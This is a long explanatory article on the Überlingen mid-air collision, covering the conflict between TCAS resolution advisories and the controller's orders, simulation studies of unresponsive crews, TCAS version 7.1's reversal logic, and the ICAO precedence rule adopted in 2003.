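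Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, with the controller's consent, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, which took up more of his attention. Controllers at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe received their own conflict alert at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision, and tried to telephone Zurich eleven times. The main system became usable again at 21:34:37, but nobody told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer the calls that then came through. Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but its rules required it to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom it could not reach.

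The appendices that open with the BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* list Skyguide's written conditions for working a sector alone: the radar and communication systems had to be working properly, and the visual conflict alert had to be operating. The work being done that night ruled out both. The controller also had help in the room that he did not know about. Management had assigned a coordinator to stay close to his workstation, and a system manager was still on duty, but nobody had told him what they were there to do.

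### What each crew had learned

The late order explains why the Tupolev's crew had two orders to choose between, but their manuals had more to do with which one they followed. A chapter of the Tu-154M's flight operations manual dated December 1999 described keeping a lookout and correctly carrying out all the controller's instructions as, together, the most important means of avoiding a collision. It described TCAS as an additional instrument. The passage that the BFU quotes does not cover conflicts between TCAS and the controller, but a crew that had learned this ranking would have good reason to obey the controller.

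The Boeing's operator had based its manual on an FAA circular. Under that circular, the pilot should respond to an RA immediately unless doing so would endanger the flight or the crew can see the other aircraft and be certain of staying clear of it. According to the FAA, the BFU considered this clear and unambiguous.

Both aircraft carried the same make of TCAS, and the manufacturer's guide was available in English and Russian. Its introduction described the equipment as a backup to air traffic control and to pilots' own lookout. A later chapter repeated the description, then told pilots that they must follow an RA even when it was inconsistent with the controller's clearance, unless they invoked their emergency authority. Strictly speaking, these passages are compatible, but "backup" can naturally mean either a second opinion that ranks below the main source or something that takes over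 once the main source has failed. The Tupolev manual fits the first meaning, while TCAS was designed on the second. A pilot who read only the introduction could easily assume the first.

Better rules had been published before the collision. In 1998, the Joint Aviation Authorities, a body of European regulators, issued training guidance that pilots with conflicting instructions should follow the resolution advisory (RA). Germany's official aeronautical publication, which covered the airspace where the collision happened, warned pilots in November 2000 never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an RA, since their system might be coordinating with another aircraft's without their knowledge. But ICAO's procedures at the time did not limit the pilot's best judgement or full authority, and an airline could write a manual that put the controller's instructions first without obviously breaching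 them.

Practice may have mattered as much as the wording of the rules. The Tupolev's three pilots and its navigator had all had TCAS training between October 2000 and January 2001. None of the crew had taken part in simulator sessions that rehearse a whole flight as a team, though the Boeing's pilots did so regularly. The first objection to the RA came about three seconds after it was issued, and the Tupolev's crew had apparently never had to settle such a disagreement before.

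The Yaizu case is different because both crews worked for the same airline. The Commission found that the operating manuals did not make the danger of flying against an RA clear enough, and that the official Japanese circular did not cover conflicting orders. The DC-10's crew recalled no controller's order that contradicted their RA, so they never had to make the choice that the 747's captain did, and the case does not show two crews applying the same weak rule differently.

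### The dispute over responsibility

The BFU stated that its purpose was to prevent accidents and not to assign blame, but others did assign blame. FlightGlobal reported that Skyguide received the widest criticism and that only the Boeing's crew received none. It also noted that the BFU had criticised the company but had not questioned the controller's competence. Skyguide accepted the findings about its training and safety management. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004), on the day the BFU published its report, the Swiss government acknowledged that errors in Switzerland had contributed to the disaster, and the Swiss president apologised to the president of Russia.

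Three of the states that took part in the investigation disagreed with parts of it, and the BFU printed their objections without comment. Russia, where the Tupolev was registered, argued that its crew could not follow the climb RA because they were already at 35,500 ft when the controller told them of traffic above them at 36,000 ft. Climbing would have seemed to take them into that traffic. This reasonably explains why they kept descending after 21:35:13, but not their actions in the 17 seconds before that message, when they had a climb RA and no report of traffic above.

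Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision, because they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller sending the Tupolev down. This argument has some merit, since the information did reach the Boeing's cockpit and the crew would have been better off knowing what it meant. But the descent orders gave the Tupolev's flight number and target height, not its position, and the captain was alone at the controls for the first two orders. To act on them, he would have had to abandon his own RA based on a guess about which aircraft the controller was addressing. Requiring pilots to do this would give up most of the benefit of TCAS coordination.

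Switzerland wanted to add another immediate cause, that the Tupolev crew had not exactly followed the controller's instruction either. He had ordered a descent to 35,000 ft, and they went through that level at about 1,900 ft/min. That is true, but at that rate the last 110 ft took less than four seconds, so it has little bearing on how the conflict arose.

Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, objected that the conclusions made individuals look at fault when their working conditions had given them too little support. It wanted the BFU to say more about why management had allowed one person to work alone that night without assessing the risk. It also complained that the conclusions left out the Tupolev crew's teamwork in the minutes before the first advisory, when they knew about the other aircraft but had not agreed on what to do. Each of the three states had a connection to one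 of the parties. Russia's and Switzerland's objections would have shifted responsibility away from their own side. Bahrain's objections were broader, though it did not ask the BFU to criticize the Boeing's crew.

Johnson, who reviewed the German report for EUROCONTROL in December 2004, had no such connection and reached a view close to Bahrain's first point. Johnson extended the BFU's timeline back to 17:50, when the controllers came on duty, and then drew diagrams linking each event to the conditions that made it more likely. Johnson counted something as a root cause if the accident could have been avoided without it. Johnson also compared the BFU's 19 recommendations with the causes it had named and found that two, on informing staff about maintenance and on providing backup telephones, did not match any of them.

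Johnson argued that the gap arose because nobody had properly assessed the risks of the computer work beforehand. An assessment might have shown that one controller would lose the visual alert, the automatic matching of flight plans and the telephones at once. If the controllers had known this, the second might not have gone to rest. Johnson therefore recommended setting staffing levels for the heaviest workload a controller could plausibly face, but warned that simply adding people can leave them bored and inattentive on quiet nights.

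The evidence for this is indirect. Johnson's diagrams label the missing assessment as an assumption, and Johnson concedes that no experiment could show whether an assessment would have uncovered the danger. But the BFU's facts fit the explanation well. The written instructions did not mention that the telephones would be off, and nobody had told the neighbouring centres about the work.

Johnson also asked what made the controller notice the conflict, a question the BFU had left open. The controller's first order came seven seconds after the traffic advisories. Johnson thought this was too close to be a coincidence and suspected that the controller had overheard something on the radio. A simpler explanation may be that the controller finished at the Friedrichshafen screen, where the FAA's timeline places him at 21:34:30, and looked back at the other screen.

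In Japan, police sent prosecutors a case for professional negligence against the 747's captain and both controllers, according to Mainichi Shimbun's *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss* (2003). They included the captain because he had not followed the RA. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding that neither the official circular nor the manuals had adequately explained that he should.

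### What to ask after a conflict of orders

An investigator should first establish what each party knew, including parties who gave no order. At 21:35:13, the Zurich controller knew that the Tupolev was descending but not that the Boeing was. The Tupolev's crew knew about the order and their own RA, and the Boeing's captain knew his RA and could hear the order to the other aircraft. The controllers in Karlsruhe had known about the convergence for almost two minutes. Together, these parties had nearly all the information needed to prevent the collision, but none had all of it.

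The investigator also needs to know when each party learned these things, and memory is unreliable on this point. The 747's captain and trainee pilot both recalled that the traffic advisory came after the controller's order, but the recordings show that it came eight seconds before. The trainee controller believed he had told the DC-10 to descend and was not aware of having told the 747 to do so. All three were probably honest. An investigator who relied on interviews would have got the sequence wrong and missed that the 747's crew had some warning before the controller spoke.

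Finally, the investigator should ask separately which rule each party had been taught. Asking only whether everyone followed procedure would have missed the main problem at Überlingen, because both crews had followed it. The investigator has to find the answer in the manuals people actually used and in what they had practised, since advice that reached only some of them could not coordinate them all.

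Investigators can answer these questions only if the records survive. The collision destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators recovered part of its data from the Tupolev's, which had stored the messages it received. The Zurich centre's system did not record whether anyone had switched the audible alert on, and no device recorded the sounds around the controller's desk. The BFU recommended installing a recorder there, like the voice recorder in a cockpit.

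## Working out the cost of one party departing from the plan

Anyone writing a precedence rule needs some idea of the harm done when one party leaves the joint plan, which depends on what the other party does at the same time. Überlingen is a convenient first example because each crew had in effect two choices, and only one combination led to a collision.

### The four outcomes at Überlingen

The Tupolev's crew could follow their RA and climb, or follow the controller and descend. The Boeing's crew could follow their RA and descend, or stay level at 36,000 ft, as they presumably would have done without TCAS. Suppose any crew that manoeuvres does so exactly as the designers of TCAS II assumed, waiting five seconds, accelerating at 0.25 g and then holding 1,500 ft/min.

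About 36 seconds passed between the RAs and the collision. The delay takes up five of them, and reaching 1,500 ft/min takes about three more, during which the aircraft moves about 40 ft. The remaining 28 seconds, at 25 ft per second, add almost 700 ft, so each manoeuvring aircraft ends up about 735 ft from its original height.

| | Boeing follows its RA and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
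| **Tupolev follows its RA and climbs** | 1,470 ft apart | 735 ft apart |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | 0 ft apart (collision) | 735 ft apart |

The controller's order was sound if the Boeing stayed level, as he expected. The BFU concluded that the order would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The collision height of 34,890 ft supports this, because a Boeing that had stayed level would have passed about 1,110 ft above the Tupolev.

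Both aircraft lost more than 735 ft because they descended faster than the example assumes. The Boeing reached 1,500 ft/min 12 seconds after its captain disconnected the autopilot, and about 2,600 ft/min 10 seconds after the RA to increase the descent. The BFU wrote that once both aircraft were descending, "the outcome was left to chance". The two descents did not match exactly, and a small difference in timing could have let one aircraft pass above the other.

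For the Tupolev's crew, climbing gave about 1,470 ft more separation than descending if the Boeing descended, and the same separation if the Boeing stayed level. Climbing was therefore at least as good in either case, and they did not need to know whether the Boeing had TCAS or what its crew had been told. For the Boeing's crew, however, descending was the best choice if the Tupolev climbed and the worst if it descended, so the result of obeying their RA depended on a crew they could not consult.

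The table leaves out the case where the Boeing climbs against its own RA, in which the Tupolev's descent would have been the right choice. Following an RA is therefore sure to be at least as good as the alternative only if the other crew does not fly against theirs. The table also leaves out the case where the Tupolev ignores both orders and stays level. With the Boeing descending, that would have left 735 ft between them, half the planned separation. The Tupolev instead flew against its RA, and all of the separation was lost.

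### Simulating crews that do not respond

One accident cannot show how much risk a departure adds on average. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) reported simulations by American and French teams that addressed this question. The teams used encounter models, which describe statistically how pairs of aircraft come close. They generated a large set of encounters from each model, then ran each set with and without TCAS.

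The events counted were near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. By the usual estimate, about one NMAC in ten could be an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A risk ratio of 2% means that for every 100 NMACs that would happen without TCAS, two happen with it, including any that TCAS causes.

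In one set of runs, both crews gave the standard response. In another, one crew ignored its RA and stayed on the path the encounter model had given it. That path might be level, or it might go in the same direction as the other aircraft's RA. The average therefore includes harmless departures as well as ones like the Tupolev's.

MITRE, an American research organisation, simulated 1,086,000 encounters from a model of US airspace. Lincoln Laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated a million from a European model and 1,140,000 from an ICAO standard model. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004) had already reported French runs of the European and ICAO models. The European model drew on about a year of French and British radar data. The ICAO model tests the reversal logic harder but does not represent any real airspace. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle,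 Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) later used 500,000 encounters from a new US model, built from nine months of nationwide radar data.

All the risk ratios below are for version 7 of TCAS II.

| Study and encounter model | Both crews respond | One crew does not respond | Other aircraft has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeitlin and colleagues, US (MITRE) | 2.3% | 9.7% | – |
| Zeitlin and colleagues, European (Lincoln Laboratory) | 2.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
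| Zeitlin and colleagues, ICAO (Lincoln Laboratory) | 1.0% | 42.2% | 28.6% |
| Chabert, European | 2.3% | 19.0% | 12.7% |
| Chabert, ICAO | 1.1% | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Espindle and colleagues, newer US | 1.61% | 9.85% | 12.46% |

In every row, TCAS still prevents more than half of the NMACs when only one crew responds. But the remaining risk is at least four times what it would be if both crews responded, and in one row 42 times.

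The size of the increase is uncertain. For an unresponsive crew in the ICAO model, Lincoln Laboratory obtained 42.2% and the French team 11.0%. Zeitlin and colleagues report both figures without reconciling them. Espindle and colleagues say that each team wrote its own version of the European model. The teams may have done the same with ICAO's. The figures are therefore better evidence that the risk rises several times over than of the exact increase.

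Some of the increase is unavoidable, because one aircraft has to provide all the separation. The rest comes from TCAS itself. Espindle and colleagues counted NMACs that TCAS failed to prevent separately from those that would not have happened without it, which engineers call induced. When one crew stopped responding, the unprevented share rose from 1.30% to 5.36% of the original NMACs, and the induced share rose from 0.31% to 4.49%. Nearly half of the remaining NMACs were therefore induced. Altimeter errors can produce an "induced" NMAC even when TCAS has increased the separation, but these errors are also present when both crews respond, so they are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold rise.

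When one crew departs from the plan, the other crew's response matters much more. Chabert simulated a slow crew that waited nine seconds, accelerated at 0.10 g and then held 500 ft/min. In the 36 seconds available at Überlingen, such a crew would move about 215 ft, compared with 735 ft for a standard crew. In the European model, the risk ratio was 5.7% when a slow crew was paired with a standard one and 19.0% when a standard crew was paired with an unresponsive one. When a slow crew was paired with an unresponsive one, the ratio rose to 86.0%, meaning TCAS removed only about a seventh of the risk.

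### Why an unresponsive partner can be worse than an aircraft without TCAS

In Lincoln Laboratory's runs of the ICAO model, meeting an aircraft whose crew did not respond to TCAS was more dangerous than meeting one without TCAS, with risk ratios of 42.2% and 28.6% respectively. This is because the unresponsive crew's computer still takes part in the coordination. It selects a direction that its own crew will not fly, and its messages restrict the choices of the crew that will respond.

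Suppose one aircraft is flying level at cruising height and another is 500 ft above it, descending at 2,000 ft/min, 35 seconds before their closest approach. If the descending aircraft has no TCAS, the level aircraft's computer projects that the descending aircraft will by then be about 670 ft below the level aircraft's present height. A climb would leave about 1,380 ft between them and a descent only about 40 ft, so the computer selects a climb.

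Now suppose that the descending aircraft also has TCAS, and that its computer chooses first. It calculates that if its own crew stops descending and climbs, the aircraft will pass about 870 ft apart without crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It selects an upward sense and sends "do not pass above", so the level aircraft's computer has to select a descent. If the descending aircraft's crew ignores its RA and the level aircraft's crew obeys, both aircraft descend and end up about 40 ft apart, unless the computers change the RAs. Without the message, the level aircraft's computer would have chosen a much better manoeuvre.

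The rules for reversals add to the problem. Against an aircraft without TCAS, a computer running version 7 could reverse its RA regardless of address, and some of these reversals could take its aircraft through the other's altitude. In a coordinated encounter, only the computer with the lower address could start a reversal, and only under stricter conditions.

An unresponsive partner was worse than one without TCAS in some simulations but not all. In Lincoln Laboratory's runs of the European model, the two risk ratios were equal. When the French team ran its models with aircraft that reported height in steps of 100 ft instead of 25 ft, the unresponsive crew was still worse in the European model (21.0% against 16.6%) but slightly better in ICAO's (12.0% against 12.4%). In the newer US model, the aircraft without TCAS was worse, but the comparison is not quite fair. That aircraft reported height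 in 100 ft steps and those with TCAS in 25 ft steps, and coarser reports make an aircraft harder to track. Overall, an aircraft that carries TCAS but ignores it gives the other crew little more protection than one without TCAS, and sometimes less.

### Why version 7 did not reverse the plan

When two aircraft are at nearly the same height and one crew flies against its RA, both aircraft may climb or descend together in a vertical chase. The remedy is to reverse both RAs, so that the first crew's RA matches what it is already doing and the crew that was following its RA goes the other way. Version 7 introduced reversals between TCAS aircraft largely for this purpose, but Chabert gives several reasons why they came too late or not at all.

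Before reversing an RA, the computer predicted how much separation the current one would achieve. It could reverse only if the prediction fell short of the target, which is 600 ft at the height of the Überlingen collision. The computer calculated this prediction as if its own crew would follow the RA, even if the aircraft was already moving the other way.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height with 25 seconds left, both descending at 1,500 ft/min, and one of them has a climb RA. Even if its crew takes another five seconds to react, a standard climb would leave it about 845 ft above the other. The plan therefore still looks good, although the actual separation is zero and will remain zero if both keep descending at that rate. The predicted separation falls below 600 ft only when about 20 seconds remain.

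A reversal in a coordinated encounter also required vertical separation. The computer could change a descent to a climb only if its aircraft was at least 100 ft above the other, and a climb to a descent only if it was at least 100 ft below. This presumably kept reversals from sending aircraft through each other's altitude. In a chase, however, the aircraft may stay within 100 ft of each other until they meet. In one simulated encounter, the computers did not reverse the RAs until two seconds after the closest approach, when the vertical gap reached 100 ft.

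The address rule could also block a reversal when the computer with the higher address was the only one to calculate that a reversal was necessary. This was not the obstacle at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's computer had the lower address. Chabert reports that TCAS worked to its specification in that collision but that the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose.

EUROCONTROL's analysts identified the fault, which they called SA01, in early 2000, before either Yaizu or Überlingen, and proposed a correction the same year. Monitoring then found cases in service. In one, over Belgium in July 2001, an aircraft climbed past its cleared level and approached another at 28,000 ft. Its crew then received a climb RA but descended, while the other crew followed a descend RA. When Chabert's team replayed the radar data with version 7, the reversal came one second before the closest approach, at which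 the aircraft were 108 ft apart. By 2006, Zeitlin and colleagues had counted 12 known incidents: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan.

The same paper estimates how often the fault might cause a collision. Aircraft of one major European airline had two such encounters in 14 months, or about 4.7 per million flight hours. An estimated 0.46% of such encounters would end in a collision. With about 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, that implies roughly one collision every four years. Because the sample is only two events, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency is wide. It runs from 0.57 to 17 encounters per million flight hours, which implies anything from one collision in 30 years to about one a year.

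### How version 7.1 detects a departure

Version 7.1 includes a correction called CP112E, which makes the computer compare its own aircraft's vertical speed with the RA. If the crew is flying the wrong way, the computer bases its projection on the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of on compliance with the RA. In the example above, the predicted separation would immediately fall from 845 ft to zero. CP112E also relaxes the 100 ft condition, so a reversal can occur while the two aircraft are at almost the same height.

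According to Chabert, the 2004 design counts an aircraft as flying against a climb RA when it descends at more than 1,200 ft/min. The computer can reverse the RA if the other aircraft is also descending, at more than 1,000 ft/min, and projecting both speeds forward puts the two within 120 ft of each other at the closest point. The same test applies to descend RAs, with the directions reversed. It does not cover RAs that only limit vertical speed, because an aircraft can comply with one of those while descending quite fast.

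It is not enough for each computer to monitor its own crew, because the computer with the lower address may be on the aircraft whose crew is obeying. For this reason, an earlier version of the correction could help in only about half of the cases. Removing the address rule would have solved the problem directly, but the designers considered the change too large and expected problems with aircraft still using older versions. Instead, they added a test that the lower-address computer can apply even when its own crew is obeying. If both aircraft are climbing or both are descending at more than 1,000 ft/min, and their projected paths come too close, that computer can start a reversal without identifying which crew has departed from the plan. The projected paths must be too close in at least two of the last three one-second cycles, so that a single bad measurement does not cause a reversal.

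The computer must also give the crew time to comply. An aircraft that is climbing when it receives a descend RA keeps rising for several seconds, even if the crew obeys immediately. The 2004 design therefore considered these reversals only when at least ten seconds had passed since the first RA. It also required at least four seconds to remain before the closest approach, because any later reversal would be useless.

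In the Belgian encounter, the revised software reversed the RAs 14 seconds before the closest approach, and the simulated separation rose from 108 ft to 635 ft. When the analysts swapped the two addresses, the reversal came 12 seconds before the closest approach and the separation was 520 ft. Simulations of Überlingen also produced a reversal more than ten seconds before the impact. The aircraft might still have collided, since the Boeing's pilots would have had to stop a fast descent and climb. But the reversal would have ended the Tupolev's climb RA, which its crew was not following, and given the Boeing's crew an instruction suited to what the Tupolev was doing.

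### What the change gains, and when it would not pay

Lincoln Laboratory tested CP112E on 250,000 encounters from a model that concentrates on this kind of conflict. The probability of an NMAC fell by 46% overall. The reduction was about 50% at most heights but only about 24% in the lowest layer, where RAs come just 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach. Under the 2004 timing limits, the computer has only one second in which it could order a reversal if the RA is issued 15 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 21 seconds if it is issued 35 seconds before. The reduction was only about 10% when the responding crew was slow, because reversing an RA requires a quick and fairly large change of course.

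Across ordinary traffic the gain is smaller, because many encounters with an unresponsive crew are not chases.

| Encounter model | Both respond, version 7 | One does not respond, version 7 | One does not respond, with CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (MITRE) | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European (Lincoln Laboratory) | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO (Lincoln Laboratory) | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The change removes between about a seventh and a quarter of the extra risk that an unresponsive crew creates. Better software can limit the damage from a departure from the plan, but in these simulations it helps far less than a second crew that responds.

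CP112E can also cause NMACs that version 7 would have avoided. Zeitlin and colleagues therefore compared the rate of NMACs that would happen only under version 7 with the rate that would happen only under CP112E. If every crew followed its RAs, CP112E would cause slightly more NMACs than it prevented, though both rates would be roughly one in ten billion flight hours or less. The two rates were equal when crews followed about 99% of RAs. As compliance fell further, keeping version 7 soon became about seven times as risky as changing. Actual compliance was well below 99%, so the case for the change was strong.

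Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, examined about 8.4 million encounters that engineers had timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. When one crew ignored its resolution advisory (RA), version 7.1 prevented 648 near mid-air collisions that version 7 had allowed and introduced 40 new ones. When both crews obeyed, it prevented none and introduced 23. In most of those 23, one aircraft was climbing or descending at about 5,000 ft/min when its RA called for the opposite direction. The aircraft needed time to stop, and the tracking lagged behind its true movement, so for a few seconds an obedient crew looked like a disobedient one. TCAS therefore misclassified the encounter as a chase and issued an unnecessary reversal. Because the encounters were deliberately extreme, these counts do not show how often any of this would happen in service.

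The same testing led the designers to drop part of CP112E. It would have blocked certain late reversals when both crews were obeying, but it worsened some encounters between obedient crews. The problem it addressed had appeared only in simulations, so the designers withdrew it to avoid delaying the rest.

When Espindle and colleagues tested the whole of version 7.1 on the newer US model, it was safer than version 7 at every rate of compliance. But version 7.1 also replaced the confusing instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", and they attributed the benefit for fully compliant crews mainly to that change. The traffic model was also different. Their result supports adopting version 7.1 as a whole, but it does not show that detecting departures is worthwhile even when everyone complies. A designer of another system would still need to compare how often parties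 depart from the plan with how often the detector would falsely detect a departure.

### What proofs can guarantee

Simulations can miss a dangerous combination of manoeuvres that is not among the millions tested. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) instead proved results about every manoeuvre within stated limits. They used hybrid games, mathematical models in which independent players make separate decisions while their aircraft move continuously. One player is a pilot following advisories from ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II. The other controls the second aircraft and may fly in whatever way makes a collision hardest to avoid, though real pilots would not do so on purpose.

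The proofs rely on a safe region, a set of conditions on the aircraft's distance, relative height, vertical speed and advisory. Checking whether an advisory lies in the region means tracing the path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the rules allow. This pilot accelerates at the minimum rate until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed, then holds that speed. The advisory is safe if this path always stays more than 500 ft horizontally or 100 ft vertically from the other aircraft. A pilot who responds more strongly will be even further away.

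This calculation is straightforward if the other aircraft holds a steady course. If it can climb or descend at will, the pilot needs acceleration in reserve. The central condition for vertical manoeuvres is:

own maximum vertical acceleration ≥ minimum acceleration for the advisory + other aircraft's maximum vertical acceleration

Suppose the advisory requires 0.25 g and the other aircraft can also accelerate at up to 0.25 g. The pilot must then be able to accelerate at 0.5 g, twice the standard response. This keeps the relative acceleration between the two aircraft at 0.25 g or more, even if the other aircraft accelerates in the same direction as hard as it can. The pilot has to allow for this worst case from the start, because ACAS X tracks the other aircraft's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

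Under these conditions, the authors proved that the pilot always has some way to avoid an NMAC, and they checked each proof with the program KeYmaera X. Their most general model allows a series of advisories and lets the other aircraft change its vertical speed repeatedly, but not turn or speed up horizontally. A simpler model allows limited horizontal manoeuvres but requires each advisory to be safe to follow indefinitely.

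The guarantee is only that a safe response exists. It does not establish that a pilot will find or fly that response, or that ACAS X always issues an advisory inside the safe region. The authors considered direct verification of the system infeasible because its main table would give at least half a trillion cases to check. The proofs also treat the two aircraft's decisions as independent and do not model coordination messages. The theorem therefore does not cover the case where a message from an unresponsive crew's computer rules out the obedient crew's only safe direction.

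The condition on acceleration limits the result further. If "maximum" means each aircraft's physical limit, the condition cannot hold for both aircraft, since each would have to out-accelerate the other. For two identical airliners, it holds for neither. It can hold for both only if each crew may assume that the other will manoeuvre well within its aircraft's limits. This assumption is much weaker than assuming the other crew will follow its RA, but it still concerns the behaviour of people who have already departed from the plan.

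## Writing the precedence rule

A precedence rule is meant to keep both crews following the joint plan. In July 2002, ICAO had no such rule that bound pilots, only pieces of one in several documents, some of which contradicted each other. By the end of 2003, it had assembled most of the rule that pilots still follow.

### What pilots could read before July 2002

ICAO publishes rules at several levels. The annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which ICAO works, contain Standards, and a state that does not apply a Standard must notify ICAO. The Procedures for Air Navigation Services (PANS) rank lower. According to *Aircraft Operations* (2018), ICAO only recommends these procedures to states, and they take effect only as far as each state enforces them. Guidance material and letters to governments carry less force than the PANS.

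Annex 2, the rules of the air, dealt with RAs in its section on right of way. An aircraft with the right of way had to hold its heading and speed, but its pilot remained responsible for taking the action that would "best avert collision", including a manoeuvre based on an RA. At Überlingen, the Tupolev had the right of way because it was approaching from the Boeing's right. Annex 2 still allowed the Tupolev's crew to manoeuvre, but left the choice of manoeuvre to them and did not cover a controller's order that conflicted with an RA.

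The plainest warning was in guidance attached to Annex 10, which consists mainly of technical specifications. It stated that manoeuvres opposite to an RA could reduce vertical separation and "therefore must be avoided", particularly when both aircraft had ACAS. The BFU found this clear enough but thought it was in the wrong place, since a pilot would be more likely to look in Annex 2 or the operating procedures.

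ICAO had also sent states a set of proposed training objectives in August 1997. Under these objectives, a pilot who received conflicting instructions from a controller and an RA at the same time "should follow the RA". A pilot who decided not to follow an RA should at least not change vertical speed in the opposite direction. The objectives also required each airline to specify when its crews need not follow an RA, rather than have this "left to the discretion of a crew".

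The operating procedures in PANS-OPS, the part of the PANS that covers aircraft operations, gave crews that discretion. They presented ACAS as an aid to the pilot, and nothing in them was to prevent pilots-in-command from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to resolve a traffic conflict. An airline relying on PANS-OPS could reasonably have left the decision to its crews, whereas the training objectives would have led it to tell them to follow the RA.

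National law could be just as unclear. Germany's air traffic regulations kept pilots responsible for avoiding a collision despite the right-of-way rules, and this also applied to manoeuvres "recommended" by equipment on board. The BFU pointed out that this could mean either that pilots had to follow an RA whatever the right-of-way rules required, or that they could disregard both the rules and the RA.

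### Where the discretion clause was

FlightGlobal placed the "best judgement" clause in Annex 2 and concluded that neither crew at Überlingen had departed from that annex. The clause was actually in PANS-OPS, Volume I, Part VIII, Chapter 3. Both the BFU's reprint of the old text and ICAO's 2003 revision show it there as paragraph 3.1.2. The mistake is understandable because Annex 2 had a similar-sounding clause, beginning "nothing in these rules", and a note beneath it referred readers to the PANS-OPS chapter for the procedures.

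The clause in Annex 2 keeps pilots responsible for avoiding a collision even when the other aircraft has the duty to give way. The clause in PANS-OPS instead lets them choose between courses of action, including, on its face, rejecting an RA. Because that clause was in PANS-OPS, ICAO could rewrite it without amending a Standard, but states would then have no treaty obligation to report that they had not adopted the new text.

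FlightGlobal was right that, in practice, a crew could fly against an RA without clearly breaching ICAO's operating rules. It also suggested that the discretion clause might survive the coming revision, and the clause did survive.

### From a letter to a rule

ICAO's first step left its rules unchanged. In *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter dated 30 August, ICAO's Secretary General asked governments to check that their own documents and those of their airlines highlighted the critical importance of following an RA and of not manoeuvring opposite to it, even if a controller gave conflicting instructions. Airlines were to put suitable procedures in their manuals, train crews in them and test crews on them at regular proficiency checks.

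The letter responded mainly to Japan's report on Yaizu, though it also mentioned the continuing German investigation. It had little binding text to cite. For the duty to follow an RA over a controller's instruction, it quoted the 1997 training objective, which used the word "should", and attached the full set of objectives again. It listed the PANS-OPS chapter among its references but did not quote the discretion clause. The BFU later included the letter among the texts published before the collision and dated it 8 August 1997, which is actually the date of the attached objectives.

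On 1 October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO change Annex 2, Annex 6 (on the operation of aircraft) and PANS-OPS so that pilots would have to follow RAs. Its wording closed a gap in the 1997 objective, which covered only instructions that arrived "simultaneously". At Überlingen the controller began his order seven seconds before the RA and repeated it seven seconds after. A crew could therefore have argued that it was already carrying out a valid order when the RA came. The BFU wanted the duty to apply whether the contrary instruction came "prior to, during, or after" the RA, and to last until TCAS showed the conflict was over.

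ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, its technical body, was due to begin its review six days later. It then consulted states on two amendments, and most supported them, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). ICAO's governing Council adopted the amendment to Annex 6 on 13 March 2003, and it became applicable on 27 November. The amendment requires an airline's operations manual to contain policy, instructions, procedures and training requirements for avoiding collisions and using ACAS, but it does not require pilots to follow RAs. A note refers the reader to PANS for the procedures.

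The duty to follow an RA was included in the revised PANS-OPS, which the Council approved for use in 2003. The binding Standard therefore requires an airline to have a policy, while the lower-ranking procedures set out what that policy should be. The BFU had asked for more, and in May 2004 it again urged ICAO to make Annex 2, Annex 6, PANS and the guidance material consistent.

ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* contains the 2003 text, which is compared below with the version in force at the time of the collision.

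| During an RA, the pilot must | Before July 2002 | From 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the RA immediately | No such duty | Yes, unless this would jeopardise the aeroplane's safety |
| Follow it even against a controller's instruction | No such duty | Yes |
| Not manoeuvre in the opposite sense | No such duty | Yes |
| Comply promptly if the RA changes | No such duty | Yes |
| Deviate no more than necessary | Yes | Yes |
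| Notify the controller | Yes | Yes |
| Return promptly to the clearance | Yes | Yes |

The old procedures allowed a pilot to deviate from a clearance because of an RA, but did not require it. They covered how far to deviate, whom to tell and when to return to the clearance.

### The rule in 2026

The rule for pilots in 2026 is essentially the same as in 2003. ICAO moved the chapter into a new third volume of PANS-OPS in 2018, and that volume's 2021 and 2022 amendments covered other subjects, such as flight tracking and crew briefings. ACAS X has not required a different rule either. ICAO expected no resulting changes to Annex 6 or PANS-OPS when it proposed adding ACAS X to the international standard.

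In Britain the duties are legally binding. The CAA's text, SERA.11014, lists the same eight duties as PANS-OPS in almost the same words. Each deals with a different way the encounter could go wrong.

Following the RA immediately preserves separation. At 1,500 ft/min, each second of delay means 25 ft less. Crews may be tempted to look for the other aircraft first, and a caution in the Tupolev's manual had apparently told its crews to do so. ICAO warns that the aircraft a crew sees may not be the one that caused the RA, and that visual judgement may mislead, particularly at night. At Überlingen both crews saw the other aircraft before the collision, but the two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots in the dark. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have judged the distance or closing speed until the last few seconds.

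Pilots must follow an RA even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction because, ICAO reasons, the controller may contradict the RA without knowing about it. The pilot does not have to decide whether the controller is competent or has noticed the traffic. The duty applies regardless of when the controller gives the instruction, so it covers both the first and the second order at Überlingen.

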